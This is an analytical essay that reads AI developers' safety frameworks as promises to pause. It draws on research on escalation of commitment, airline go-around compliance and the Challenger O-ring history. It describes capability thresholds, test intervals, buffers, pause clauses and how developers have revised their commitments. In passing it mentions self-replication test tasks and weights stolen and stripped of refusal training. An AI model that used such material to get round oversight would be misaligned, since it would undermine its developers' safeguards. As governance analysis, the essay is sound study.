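# If-then commitments in AI safety frameworks as conditions for stopping

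## What is an if-then commitment, and why read it as a condition for stopping?

An if-then commitment is an AI developer's promise that if one of its models has a stated dangerous ability, stated protections will be in place, and that the developer will hold the model back if they are not ready. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable models have published policies on catastrophic risk, known as safety frameworks, that contain such promises. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

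The usual example is biological weapons. Very few people know how to make them, but a model that could coach a beginner through the work would in effect give an expert adviser to anyone with access to it. So a developer might promise not to release such a model until users cannot coax that help out of it and thieves cannot easily steal it. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, set out a commitment of this kind in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. His general formula is "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place", and he adds that the developer will delay release, further development or both if it needs time to put the mitigations in place.

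### The parts of a commitment

A commitment like this has five parts: a capability threshold, a test, a trigger, required safeguards and a consequence.

The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the developer must provide stronger protection. Karnofsky put it at the point where a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He imagined someone with a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, who would have a better than 10% chance of success with the model's help. He did not specify how much damage counts as catastrophic.

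Nobody can test for that directly, because it would mean giving beginners a laboratory and the model, asking them to build and release the weapon, and comparing them with a group who had no model. Developers use substitutes instead. They can set volunteers similar laboratory tasks with a pathogen that does not spread between people. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model over chat, see where the advice helps most, and turn the transcripts into quick automated tests. Most often they just ask the model hard questions about biology and chemistry. Answering questions is easier than advising on a real weapon, so a model that does badly is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well may not have reached it.

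The trigger therefore needs its own name. It is the finding that, under the framework's text, obliges the developer to act, and a careful drafter sets it some way below the threshold to leave a margin. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections on new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons, which is a much lower bar than showing that the models could help.

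Karnofsky requires two kinds of safeguards. The developer may release the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice. It must also store the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone with a copy can remove the model's training to refuse.

The commitment also needs a consequence, because without one it only states good intentions. A developer that cannot provide these safeguards should not release the model, or even keep it in storage, until it can. Karnofsky thought this would probably mean pausing further development once warning signs appeared.

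In a voluntary framework, the developer usually chooses the test, reads the result and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the next edition of the same report, found no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

### Where the form came from

Anthropic published the first of these policies on 19 September 2023. A week later METR, then called ARC Evals, made the general case for them in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It wanted developers to state their limits, the protections they needed, how they would evaluate models, how they would respond if a model passed the limits, and how outsiders could hold them to account. Under accountability, METR already addressed revisions, asking that changes to a policy not happen "in a rushed or opaque way".

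If-then commitments were attractive partly because people who disagreed about the danger could sign up to the same text. Someone who expects dangerous models soon will expect strong safeguards soon, while a person who thinks the worry is premature will expect little beyond some tests.

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of this type, and four more joined later. They committed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations could not keep the risk below those thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still found twelve in September 2026. Several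 Seoul signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published a framework when METR updated its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in late 2025.

The promises are also no longer purely voluntary. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to maintain one.

### Why people fail to stop

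A family is about to drive to a wedding on the far side of a mountain pass. The forecast is good, but they agree that if there is snow on the ground at the last petrol station before the pass, they will stop there. Five hours later they reach the station and find snow on the ground.

If they stop, the five hours of driving will feel wasted, although those hours are gone either way. If that feeling helps push them up the hill, they are showing escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a chosen course after evidence that it is failing, partly because of what they have already put in. They may also drive on without any thought of waste. They made the plan in good weather, are still thinking about arriving by six, and see the snow more as a nuisance than as a reason to reconsider. Psychologists call this plan continuation bias, the tendency to carry on with a plan after conditions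 have changed enough to require a different one.

The rule they agreed at breakfast is an abandonment condition, meaning that people will stop or suspend what they are doing if a fact they named in advance turns out to be true. They chose the rule before they had invested anything or come under pressure, and they only have to look at the ground to apply it.

An if-then commitment has the same structure, and some of its early supporters described it in those terms. METR defined a responsible scaling policy partly by the conditions under which continuing would be too dangerous. The essay *RSPs are pauses done right* called the central idea "evaluation-gated scaling", meaning that a laboratory may build bigger models only if its test results allow it. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said that perhaps the most notable part of its policy was the commitment to pause scaling or delay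 release whenever its safety procedures fell behind. The pressures look similar too, because by the time a model nears a threshold, its developer has usually paid for the training and made plans for the product.

Karnofsky has resisted this reading. Replying to critics under his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argued that his writing on if-then commitments had always envisioned them having their effect through regulation, and had generally discussed "escape clauses" for the case where less careful rivals race ahead. Both METR's 2023 page and his 2024 paper do contain such a clause, but the 2024 definition also includes the delay, with no exception attached. Reading the frameworks as conditions for stopping is therefore a fair account of what developers promised, though somewhat less fair as an account of what every supporter hoped the promise would achieve.

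A framework can work without any developer ever pausing. METR hoped that a developer wanting to keep scaling would be forced to get its protections ready in time, in which case it wouldn't need to pause. The absence of a pause is therefore only weak evidence of failure. It isn't evidence of success either, since a developer that wrongly convinced itself that its safeguards were adequate would also never pause.

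### Waiting for the plough, or going home

The family at the petrol station can wait for the snowplough and still try to get to the wedding, or they can give up on the wedding and drive home.

Most frameworks promise a pause that ends once safeguards are ready. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight, and most of the wording it quotes includes an "until". Microsoft would pause until mitigations had caught up with the risk. Amazon would hold a model back until it had added the right safeguards. Meta labels its highest tier "Stop development", but its procedure allows work to resume once the company has found adequate mitigations. Even the indefinite pause that METR floated in 2023, for models that might cause human extinction or automate AI research, was to last only until protective measures had made enough progress.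 The Seoul text comes closest to a commitment to give up a model, but that too depends on whether mitigations exist.

Suspension is probably the right promise when better safeguards can remove the danger, since it would be silly to scrap a useful model permanently because a filter was three months late. But a suspension is harder for outsiders to check than a decision to scrap a model, because it ends when somebody, normally an employee of the developer, judges the safeguards sufficient. At OpenAI, for instance, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on release and may accept whatever risk remains. During the suspension, the pressure to carry on becomes pressure to judge the safeguards good enough.

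### Two things a developer can cling to

So far the course of action has been building more capable models. A developer's safety policy is also a course of action, which it can cling to or abandon. A company might keep running tests that its own staff no longer believe in because it has staked its reputation on them. That would also be escalation of commitment, and the failing project would be the policy.

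A developer can therefore abandon its policy and keep building models by making one edit. Similarly, if the family strike out their rule and drive over the pass, they give up the rule but continue the trip.

Much of the disagreement over these documents arises because people are judging different courses of action. In February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped its earlier promise to pause unilaterally. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, reports two of the company's reasons in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A developer that slowed down alone would fall behind less responsible ones, and the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. If the second reason is right, the old policy was failing and it was sensible to drop it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz,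 in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described the same revision as the abandonment of many earlier commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Both descriptions can be true, because GovAI's account of the incentives concerns how well the policy was working, while Mowshowitz's complaint concerns what could now stop the company from developing its next model.

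One commenter under Karnofsky's post argued that nobody has committed to pausing on a condition if they can change the commitment whenever they like. This is partly right, but it goes too far, because a framework that nobody could revise would have locked in early mistakes. METR called the science of testing for catastrophic risks "very new", and Karnofsky warned in 2024 that many of the tests and mitigations then in use could look ill-conceived within a year or two. Anthropic alone has published nine versions of its policy, by the count in METR's *Published company policies*, but we can infer very little about good faith from that number alone.

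The reason for changing the text matters. Suppose the father at the petrol station points out that a plough has just been through and the road over the pass is gritted. Or suppose he says that when they agreed on "snow" they really meant deep snow. Either remark relaxes the rule and gets the family to the wedding, but only the first gives them new information about the danger, while the second just reflects how badly he wants to arrive.

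Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions of safety frameworks, commitment by commitment, using Anthropic's Claude models for much of the coding. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (about three in four) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu drew no conclusion about motive, and the figures would not support one, because fixing a badly drafted rule and escaping an inconvenient one can both count as a weakening. It therefore remains open whether developers who rewrite the conditions on which they promised to stop are honestly updating on what they have learned or escaping a stop they no longer want to make.

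## Do conditions for stopping work when people set them in advance?

Conditions set in advance seem to help people stop, but only somewhat, and a rule that people write for themselves seems to help very little. Most of the evidence comes from role-plays about money. In two real cases, aviation and the Space Shuttle programme, professionals carried on despite limits that lives depended on.

### Why people put more into a failing project

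Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, ran the experiment that started this research, asking 240 business students to play a manager investing a company's money. Some students made the first investment themselves, while others took over after someone else had made it. Some learned that the investment had gone well and others that it had gone badly, and then all of them decided how much more to invest. The students who had chosen a failing investment themselves put in the most.

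The usual explanation is self-justification. Stopping means admitting that the first decision was a mistake, and another payment postpones the admission. *Escalation of Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making* (Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman, 1984) later examined this idea in a role-play with 183 people. If this explanation is right, it should help to give the decision to someone who didn't make the first one. Staw and a colleague, Jerry Ross, later advised companies to do this, either by replacing managers in the middle of a project or by having different people make the first and later decisions.

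Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested the advice on 123 employees of an international engineering firm. The employees imagined running a division that had spent $60,000 of a $100,000 budget trying to win a $1 million sale. The customer now looked likely to buy from a competitor. The employees could stop and lose the $60,000, or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20% chance of getting everything back. Stopping would lose less on average, because carrying on had an expected loss of $80,000.

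Half the employees read that they had approved the budget themselves, and half that a predecessor had. The researchers also varied the feedback. Some employees read that the decision maker had shown good judgement, and others that the spending could be viewed as a disaster and showed poor judgement.

| Who approved the budget | Carried on after kind feedback | Carried on after harsh feedback |
|---|---|---|
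| The employee | 21 of 31 | 9 of 29 |
| A predecessor | 11 of 28 | 15 of 30 |

With the feedback groups combined, half of the people who had approved the budget carried on, as did 45% of those who had inherited it, so changing the manager made very little difference on its own. Blame made people stop, whereas the self-justification theory would predict that they'd persist. Dunegan and colleagues think that people who hear that they have judged well see less risk in continuing, and they advise companies to keep the original managers and be blunt about bad results. But one firm and an imaginary budget are thin evidence for these conclusions. The wording of the choice also changed along with the feedback ("save the remaining $40,000" or "accept a loss of $60,000"), so it's hard to tell which of the two affected people's decisions.

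Staw's original finding is less secure than its fame suggests. FORRT, a group that promotes open research, keeps an online atlas of replications, and its entry for *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists two attempts to repeat the experiment. Białek and colleagues (2021) tested 365 people and found no escalation. Their participants invested more in the more promising projects. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) asked whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation, and FORRT classes their results as mixed. These replications are a good reason not to treat escalation as universal, but they don't overturn the wider literature, which now includes field and archival studies and has also linked escalation to money already spent and to how nearly finished a project is.

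### Who writes the limit

People can also stop too early. Heath (1995), in *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs*, argued that people control their spending with mental budgets. They set a limit for a kind of expense, track what they spend, and stop when they reach the limit. Someone who has used up a $100 budget for repairing an old bicycle may refuse to buy a final $10 part that would make the bicycle worth $200. Heath found support for this in a laboratory study with real money, in which people stopped investing because of what they had already spent, even though continuing would have been profitable.

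So people can stick to a limit even when it is set at the wrong level. Heath's budgets were also easier to check than many stopping conditions, because anyone can add up what they have spent.

*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) reports the most useful experiments here, because they used senior executives and compared several remedies. The executives had to decide whether to withdraw a new product whose launch had failed, and they showed a strong bias towards keeping it. The researchers then tested five ways to improve the decision.

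Giving the executives better information did not help much, and neither did having them commit at launch to a stopping rule they had written themselves. Having them commit at launch to a rule already set for them worked better, and having a new person decide whether to stop worked marginally better still. No remedy removed the bias completely.

The difference between the two kinds of rule is surprising because both were in place before the bad news arrived. One plausible reason is that people who believe in a product write a lenient rule for it. Another is that they feel entitled to reinterpret a rule they wrote, as the father at the petrol station did when he explained what they had really meant by "snow". He would find this harder to say if the mountain rescue service had set the rule, and harder still if an aunt with no interest in the wedding were deciding.

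What the newcomer already believes may partly explain why a new decision maker helped these executives but hardly mattered at the engineering firm. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) distinguishes three paths to escalation in product launches. Two depend on a manager's involvement in the first decision, so replacing the manager should block both. The third is belief inertia, in which an early opinion of the product distorts how people interpret later news. A newcomer briefed only by the project's champions could easily adopt their belief without having taken part in the decision. Someone who is to judge a project independently therefore probably needs to examine the evidence themselves, as well as have a different job title.

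### Does it help to have an audience?

Evidence is mixed on whether people are more likely to keep to a limit if they announce it in public, where others would notice them dropping it. In several experiments, people who had to justify their decisions to others escalated less. But the wish to save face is also one reason people keep going. In games where players keep paying in pursuit of a prize, economic considerations matter more at the start and saving face matters more later, when a limit is supposed to stop them.

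What people are held accountable for probably affects whether they stop. A manager judged on whether the project succeeds can find one more gamble on success attractive. Researchers have had better results with process accountability, where people answer for how they reached a decision, because it gives them a reason to look at bad news fairly.

Requiring people to explain their decisions has limits. Boehne and Paese (2002) gave participants a hypothetical property development and told them they would have to explain their reasoning to the experimenter. Participants could work out from the sales price whether finishing the project made economic sense, but they still gave too much weight to how close it was to completion. Being nearly finished will often sound like a reason to continue, even to an audience that asks for an explanation.

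### Landing when the rule is to go around

Airlines have a very clear stopping rule. By a certain height in its descent to the runway, an aircraft should be on the right path and at the right speed, with its wheels and flaps set for landing. If it isn't, the approach is unstable and the crew should go around, which means climbing away and trying again. Under the usual guidance, that height was 1,000 feet in cloud or poor visibility and 500 feet in clear weather.

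Flight crews rarely go around, meaning abandon the landing, when their approach is unstable. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the nonprofit Flight Safety Foundation, found that about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around. Since 3.5 to 4% of all approaches are unstable, crews flying 10,000 approaches should go around 350 to 400 times, but they do so only about 10 to 12 times.

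About 65% of accidents happen during approach and landing, and an earlier study by the foundation concluded that crews could have avoided 83% of runway excursions (aircraft running off the side or end of a runway) by going around.

To find out why crews land anyway, the project surveyed 2,340 pilots, who had a median of 10,000 flying hours. In the previous five years, some had landed from one unstable approach and gone around from another. The researchers randomly assigned these pilots to recall one event or the other, so that differences in their answers would reflect the situation more than the type of pilot.

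Pilots recalling a go-around rated the instability as much riskier than those recalling a landing did, at 4.2 against 2.4 on a six-point scale. Part of this gap reflected a real difference in risk, because the flights that went around had more often strayed from the flight path and met wind shear. But the pilots who landed tended to agree afterwards that they should not have made that choice, scoring 4.2 on that question, compared with 1.4 for the pilots who went around. Memory may have exaggerated the contrast, as it usually does once people know the outcome.

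Fear of punishment for stopping explains little about why pilots continue unstable approaches. Only 3 to 7% of pilots, depending on the group, said their company reprimanded crews for going around. No more than half said it reprimanded crews for landing from an unstable approach, so compliance depended largely on whether pilots agreed with the rule.

Managers were not watching closely either. In a second survey, only 34 of 128 airline managers estimated how often crews across the industry obeyed the rule, and their average guess was 20%. Many airlines' flight-data programmes also raised an alert only when an aircraft broke more than one of the criteria for a stable approach, although most airlines' written policies call for a go-around after one. Blajev and Curtis ask why crews should worry about approaches that their managers don't want to hear about.

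The pilots may be right that the rule is unrealistic, and experienced people may be sensibly ignoring it. Only 3% go around, but nearly all of the other 97% land safely, and going around has its own dangers. By the crews' own reports, one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as taking the aircraft beyond its performance limits.

The report partly accepts this complaint but notes that it may also be a rationalisation by pilots who have already broken the rule. It proposes three gates, which would relax the rule while there is still time to correct the aircraft and tighten it after that. The crew should have selected the landing configuration by 1,000 feet, and the aircraft should be fully stable by 500 feet, but neither gate makes a go-around compulsory. If the aircraft is still unstable at 300 feet or below, the crew must go around immediately.

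This is a respectable way to loosen a limit. The foundation had evidence about where the risk was, it considered the danger of stopping as well as of continuing, and its reviewers wanted an operational trial before it formally changed its guidelines. In 2017, the idea that pilots would obey the more realistic rule was still a prediction.

A few airlines show that low compliance is not inevitable. The report describes off-the-record conversations suggesting that a couple of them had compliance rates approaching 100%. It would be good to know how they did it and whether an audit would confirm their figures.

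### How NASA's limit moved

Airline pilots mostly broke their rule without changing it. In the Space Shuttle programme, the people responsible for the rule kept changing what counted as acceptable.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of the shuttle's two booster rockets so that hot gas could not escape through the side. After some flights, engineers found that the gas had eroded the rings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, interviewed in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, says the engineers tested the damage, thought they understood it and accepted it. The next launch went well, but after a few more the erosion came back. Each time, a second ring held. NASA waived the requirements for the O-rings, in effect allowing the shuttle to fly with a little erosion, when it could have stopped flying and redesigned the joint. Vaughan says the engineers "continually expanded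 the bounds of acceptable risk".

Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. The cycle begins when the organisation officially acknowledges a sign of danger. Engineers review the evidence, managers formally accept the risk, and the shuttle flies. When the next sign appears, people compare it with what they accepted last time rather than with the original standard. Each step looks small, and nobody has to decide on the whole change from the first standard to the last.

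A successful flight is weak evidence that a joint works. A joint that fails once in 25 flights has about a two-in-three chance of surviving the first ten. NASA's repeated fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan's conclusion that the engineering analysis and the later successes had convinced people it was safe to fly, and that no one was playing Russian roulette. The chapter *System Effects* adds that the shuttle was an experimental vehicle and many of its parts had anomalies on every mission, so the erosion did not stand out as the warning it seems in hindsight.

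The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident was harsher. It found that managers at NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. It also found that as the problem got worse, NASA played it down in briefings and reports to management. Each account can be true of different people, since an engineer may sincerely accept a risk that a manager then plays down.

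A plain temperature limit might have stopped Challenger's last launch, in January 1986. Thiokol at first advised in writing against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Its management then withdrew the advice, although its engineers still opposed the launch. The Presidential Commission found that the people who decided to launch didn't know about the original advice or the engineers' opposition, and thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. The shuttle broke apart soon after take-off, killing all seven people on board.

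The temperature limit was specific and easy to check. But Thiokol's engineers proposed it the night before the Challenger launch, to people who wanted to fly, and they did not have enough data to prove that flying was unsafe. If NASA had agreed to the limit a year earlier, the people who wanted to launch would have had to show why it no longer applied.

### What helps a limit hold

The evidence favours some features over others, with varying confidence.

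- Somebody outside the project should fix the limit. This has the best direct support, from the executives who held to a fixed rule better than to their own, though it rests on one set of experiments about product launches.

- The limit should be specific enough that people can tell when they have reached it. Blajev and Curtis thought automatic cockpit alerts might do more than anything else to improve go-around decisions, because an alarm leaves the pilot less to interpret. A precise number is not enough, though, since crews had precise numbers and landed anyway.

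- The person who decides should have no stake in continuing, and should see the evidence at first hand. The executives' results support this and the engineering firm's do not, so it is promising but unsettled.

- Other people should know the limit and be free to point at it. Of the pilots who went around, 56% remembered somebody prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who landed. This supports a colleague who speaks up more directly than it supports a public announcement, for which the evidence is mostly indirect.

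- Someone should count how often people break the limit, and respond when they do. No experiment here tests this, but the airline managers' guesses show how far a rule can decay without its owners noticing.

- People should agree any exceptions before they need them, and should judge each new case against the original limit. One airline example in the report concerns a rule that a crew must go around if the aircraft has not touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. On a long, dry runway a crew might extend this to ten seconds, but only if everyone agrees before the descent and there is a set margin of spare runway. On a short, wet runway there would be no extension.

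### From the cockpit to the company

We can learn only a little from student experiments about how a company developing an AI model would behave. The students spent imaginary money and decided alone in a short session. A company has a board, lawyers and months to think, any of which might correct an individual's bias or make it harder to detect. The studies with executives and engineers are closer to a company's situation, but they too were exercises with no career at stake.

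The experimenters also knew the right answer. They could call it escalation when an employee took the $40,000 gamble because they had designed the gamble to be a bad one. Nobody can calculate whether going ahead with a model that might help someone make a weapon is a bad gamble. A developer that continues past a warning may be escalating, or it may have correctly judged that the warning was false, and outsiders may not be able to tell which.

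The foundation could calculate a compliance rate for pilots because their decisions have real consequences and recur thousands of times. AI developers have had only a handful of models near a threshold, too few for a meaningful percentage. A go-around takes some fuel and a few minutes, while a pause in development could set a company back months and lose it customers. Pilots also don't have to worry about a rival getting ahead while they go around. If pilots, whose own lives are at risk, so rarely accept a minor interruption, it would be optimistic to expect companies to accept a major one just because they wrote it down. Developers may find it easier to comply in one respect, since they can prepare safeguards long in advance, while a pilot has seconds to decide.

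The shuttle is the closest match to AI development. NASA flew an experimental machine a small number of times under pressure to keep flying, and it could waive its own requirements. Each successful flight made the next waiver easier to justify. An AI developer that judges its own compliance is in a similar position, and it relies on the kind of self-written rule that did little to make Boulding's executives stop.

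## What did the first frameworks promise to stop, and when?

In the earliest frameworks, Anthropic committed to pause training, OpenAI to withhold release at one level of risk and halt development at the next, and Google DeepMind to pause or take some other precaution. Few of these commitments were precise enough for an outsider to tell in advance what would trigger them.

Anthropic (2023) published the first framework, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed three months later. In May 2024, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced Google DeepMind's framework in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. Meta (2025) and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 (2025) published theirs in February 2025, and both tied them to the Seoul commitments. Newer versions have since replaced several of these frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now at version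 3.4, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) at version 3.1, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* at version 2.

### What sets the promise off

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. It put Claude 2 at ASL-2, meaning a model with early signs of dangerous abilities but no real risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already allow, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep itself running without human help. By catastrophe, Anthropic meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

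Anthropic's trigger for self-copying was the most exact in any of the five frameworks. It listed five sample tasks, each of which would take a human expert roughly 2 to 8 hours. One was to write a simple program that spreads itself across unprotected computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks, which meant three of the five, set off the trigger. But Anthropic called the tasks placeholders and expected them to change substantially. It set no score for misuse because it was still working out with biosecurity experts what to measure.

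OpenAI graded each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It did this before and after adding protections, and the grade after protections determined whether the company could go ahead. A model was high for weapons if it gave someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, enough help to create a threat. It was critical if it gave anyone enough help to create a known threat. OpenAI did not say what test results would amount to either grade, and its sample scorecard had "X%" in place of numbers.

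One unusual strength of OpenAI's trigger was that a forecast could set it off. In one scenario the company worked through, staff find a better way to prompt a model and forecast that a system in training will reach the critical grade for cybersecurity within six months. If the chief executive accepts the forecast, training stops until protections are in place, even though no model has yet reached that grade.

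Google DeepMind (2024) named seven "Critical Capability Levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. One was the ability to triple the rate at which a leading laboratory's algorithms improve. The trigger was a model passing a set of early warning tests, which the company had yet to define.

Meta began with the disasters it wanted to prevent, such as a fully automated break-in at a well-defended company. Its highest trigger was a finding that a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could lead to such a disaster. Because of the word "uniquely", a model might no longer meet the trigger once a rival releases a similar one. Anthropic had ruled this out in a footnote that excluded other companies' language models from its baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom".

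G42's thresholds were the loosest. As METR quotes them, a model reached one when its capabilities "could facilitate" biological or cyber threats. G42 would also presume its model was below a threshold if the model scored worse on public tests than an outside model that evaluators had found to be definitely below that threshold. This shortcut is sensible for a company behind the leaders, provided the leaders' tests were right.

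### How often to test, and how much room to leave

A model can cross a threshold between two tests. To guard against this, a developer can design its test to trigger before the model reaches the threshold. The gap between that point and the threshold is the safety buffer.

Developers measure the buffer in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. If a new method achieves in one month of computing what the old one achieved in three, that month counts as three.

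Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and aimed for a sixfold buffer. Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the test should detect warning signs at 100 units or more. In the worst case, staff test the model at 99 units and find nothing, and the next test is due at four times that, or 396 units. That test detects the warning signs when the model is about two-thirds of the way to the danger point. Effective compute could still grow by a factor of 1.5 before the model became dangerous, which gives staff time to run the tests and decide what to do.

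The room left in the worst case is the buffer divided by the testing interval, here 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. Google DeepMind aimed to test every sixfold increase. A footnote to its *Frontier Safety Framework* described tests that the company was confident a model would trigger by the time it was sixfold short of the threshold. The worst case is therefore 6 ÷ 6 = 1, which leaves no room. With the same unlucky timing, the second test would come at 594 units, with the danger at 600. A model might trigger the tests earlier than the footnote required.

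OpenAI promised to test more often, whenever effective compute had more than doubled and after any major breakthrough in methods, but it stated no buffer. A model at 599 units, just short of the threshold, could reach almost 1,200 before the doubling rule required another test. OpenAI relied on its forecasts to catch such a model. Combining its testing interval with Anthropic's buffer would have left a threefold margin.

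Fine-tuning (a shorter round of extra training) and better tools can make a finished model more capable, so Anthropic also promised a test every three months, and Google DeepMind aimed for one after every three months of fine-tuning. Meta and G42 set no interval. Meta also said it had no fixed set of tests and would choose tests to suit each model and the latest research.

In practice, a developer can measure effective compute fairly well, but it has to guess how much more a model needs before it becomes dangerous. The sixfold buffer is only as reliable as that guess. Anthropic wrote that it had "aimed" for a sixfold buffer, which was accurate because it could not be sure of achieving one.

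### What stops

Suppose the test raises an alarm at 396 units. If Anthropic already has its ASL-3 security in place, it makes sure the security is active and continues training. Otherwise, it pauses training and studies the model, and its next step depends on what it finds.

- If the model is close to dangerous, training stays paused until the security is ready.

- If the model has already passed 600, staff lock down access to its weights at once. A group including the chief executive and the head of information security then decides whether to delete them.

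- If the test was too cautious, training can resume. Perhaps the danger point is really at 3,000 units, so that a test which goes off from 100 units upwards leaves a thirtyfold buffer instead of a sixfold one. Anthropic would then write new tests and amend the policy before going on.

Anthropic needed the last of these options, because a badly made test shouldn't stop a company permanently. But it is also the one a company eager to continue would try first, since it depends on an estimate of a number nobody can observe. The main protection is that the amendment had to come before training resumed.

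Anthropic's commitments also covered use of the model, including by its own staff. Before releasing an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would have world-class experts spend at least dozens of hours on each danger trying to get seriously harmful help from the model, and would release it only if they failed. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. This was a practical way to reduce the pressure to continue, and it may have strengthened the promise to pause more than firmer wording would have.

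OpenAI promised not to release a model that was still rated high risk after protections, and not to develop one further if it was still rated critical. The limit on release applied only to use outside the company, so staff could keep using a high-risk model internally under tighter security. OpenAI could also keep working to make a critical model safer. OpenAI (2025) restated the limit on development in an update for the Paris AI summit, more than a year after first publishing it.

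Google DeepMind left itself the most freedom. If a model passed the early warning tests before protections were ready, the company would pause release or development, "or implement additional protocols", such as a more precise early warning test. The stated aim was still that no model should reach a critical level without adequate security, but the company could comply with the text by responding to a worrying test result with another test. One critic titled an essay *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, and that description seems fair for this clause.

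Meta would withhold a high-risk model from release. It would pause development of a model that looked critical while it investigated whether another barrier would still prevent the disaster. If it found one, Meta would add new scenarios to the framework and assess the model again. That could be good science, because a model that writes a perfect attack plan is less dangerous if nobody can get the materials. But it also means that Meta could respond to a critical finding by changing the framework it uses to judge the model.

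G42 wrote the most direct pause clause of the five. In the wording METR quotes, if G42 cannot achieve the security a model needs, "further capabilities development of the model must be paused". If it cannot achieve the necessary protections against misuse, it must restrict the model's release. The clause offers no alternative to pausing and does not make the pause optional. But it covers only that model, so G42 could start another. G42 also set no deadline for deciding that it "cannot" reach a level, rather than that it is merely late.

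### Who decides, and who can change the text

Where a framework said who would make the decision, it named people inside the company. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate would decide. A Safety Advisory Group of staff would make recommendations, but the chief executive could act without the group, and the board of directors could reverse the decision. OpenAI told the group to treat a pause as a "last resort", though a potentially necessary one. At Meta, a leadership team approved releases. G42 gave oversight to a board of four of its officers, including its general counsel.

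Anthropic appointed a Responsible Scaling Officer to see that staff carried out the policy and to report quarterly to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of its governing bodies. It did not say who would rule that a test had been too cautious, which is probably the most important decision. Google DeepMind named no decision-maker in the first version of its framework.

The rules for amendment differed more. Anthropic required its board to approve each change after consulting the trust, and promised to publish the change before it took effect. It also made a narrow exception, saying it might loosen the rules substantially in an emergency, for example if a rogue state was scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and Anthropic's AI might help to stop it. The company would then consult governments and make as much of its case public as it could.

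At OpenAI, a proposed amendment to its framework needed a written case with the evidence for and against, and then went to the chief executive like any other decision. The chief executive could therefore both rule on whether a model had passed a limit and approve a new limit, unless the board intervened. At G42, officers could propose changes for the executive leadership committee to approve, and the framework was to have an outside review every year. Google DeepMind said only that it would publish substantive revisions "as appropriate".

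| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | G42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the trigger? | Passing warning tests for the next ASL | A high or critical grade, actual or forecast | Passing early warning tests | Significant help with a disaster scenario, or uniquely enabling one | Reaching a biological or cyber threshold |
| How often must it test? | Every 4x in effective compute and every 3 months; 6x buffer | Every rise above 2x and after breakthroughs; no stated buffer | Aims for every 6x and every 3 months of fine-tuning; 6x buffer | No fixed interval | Throughout a model's life; no fixed interval |
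| What stops? | Training, internal use and release | Outside release at high; development at critical | Release or development, unless other protocols take their place | Release at high; development at critical | Release or development, depending on which safeguard is missing |
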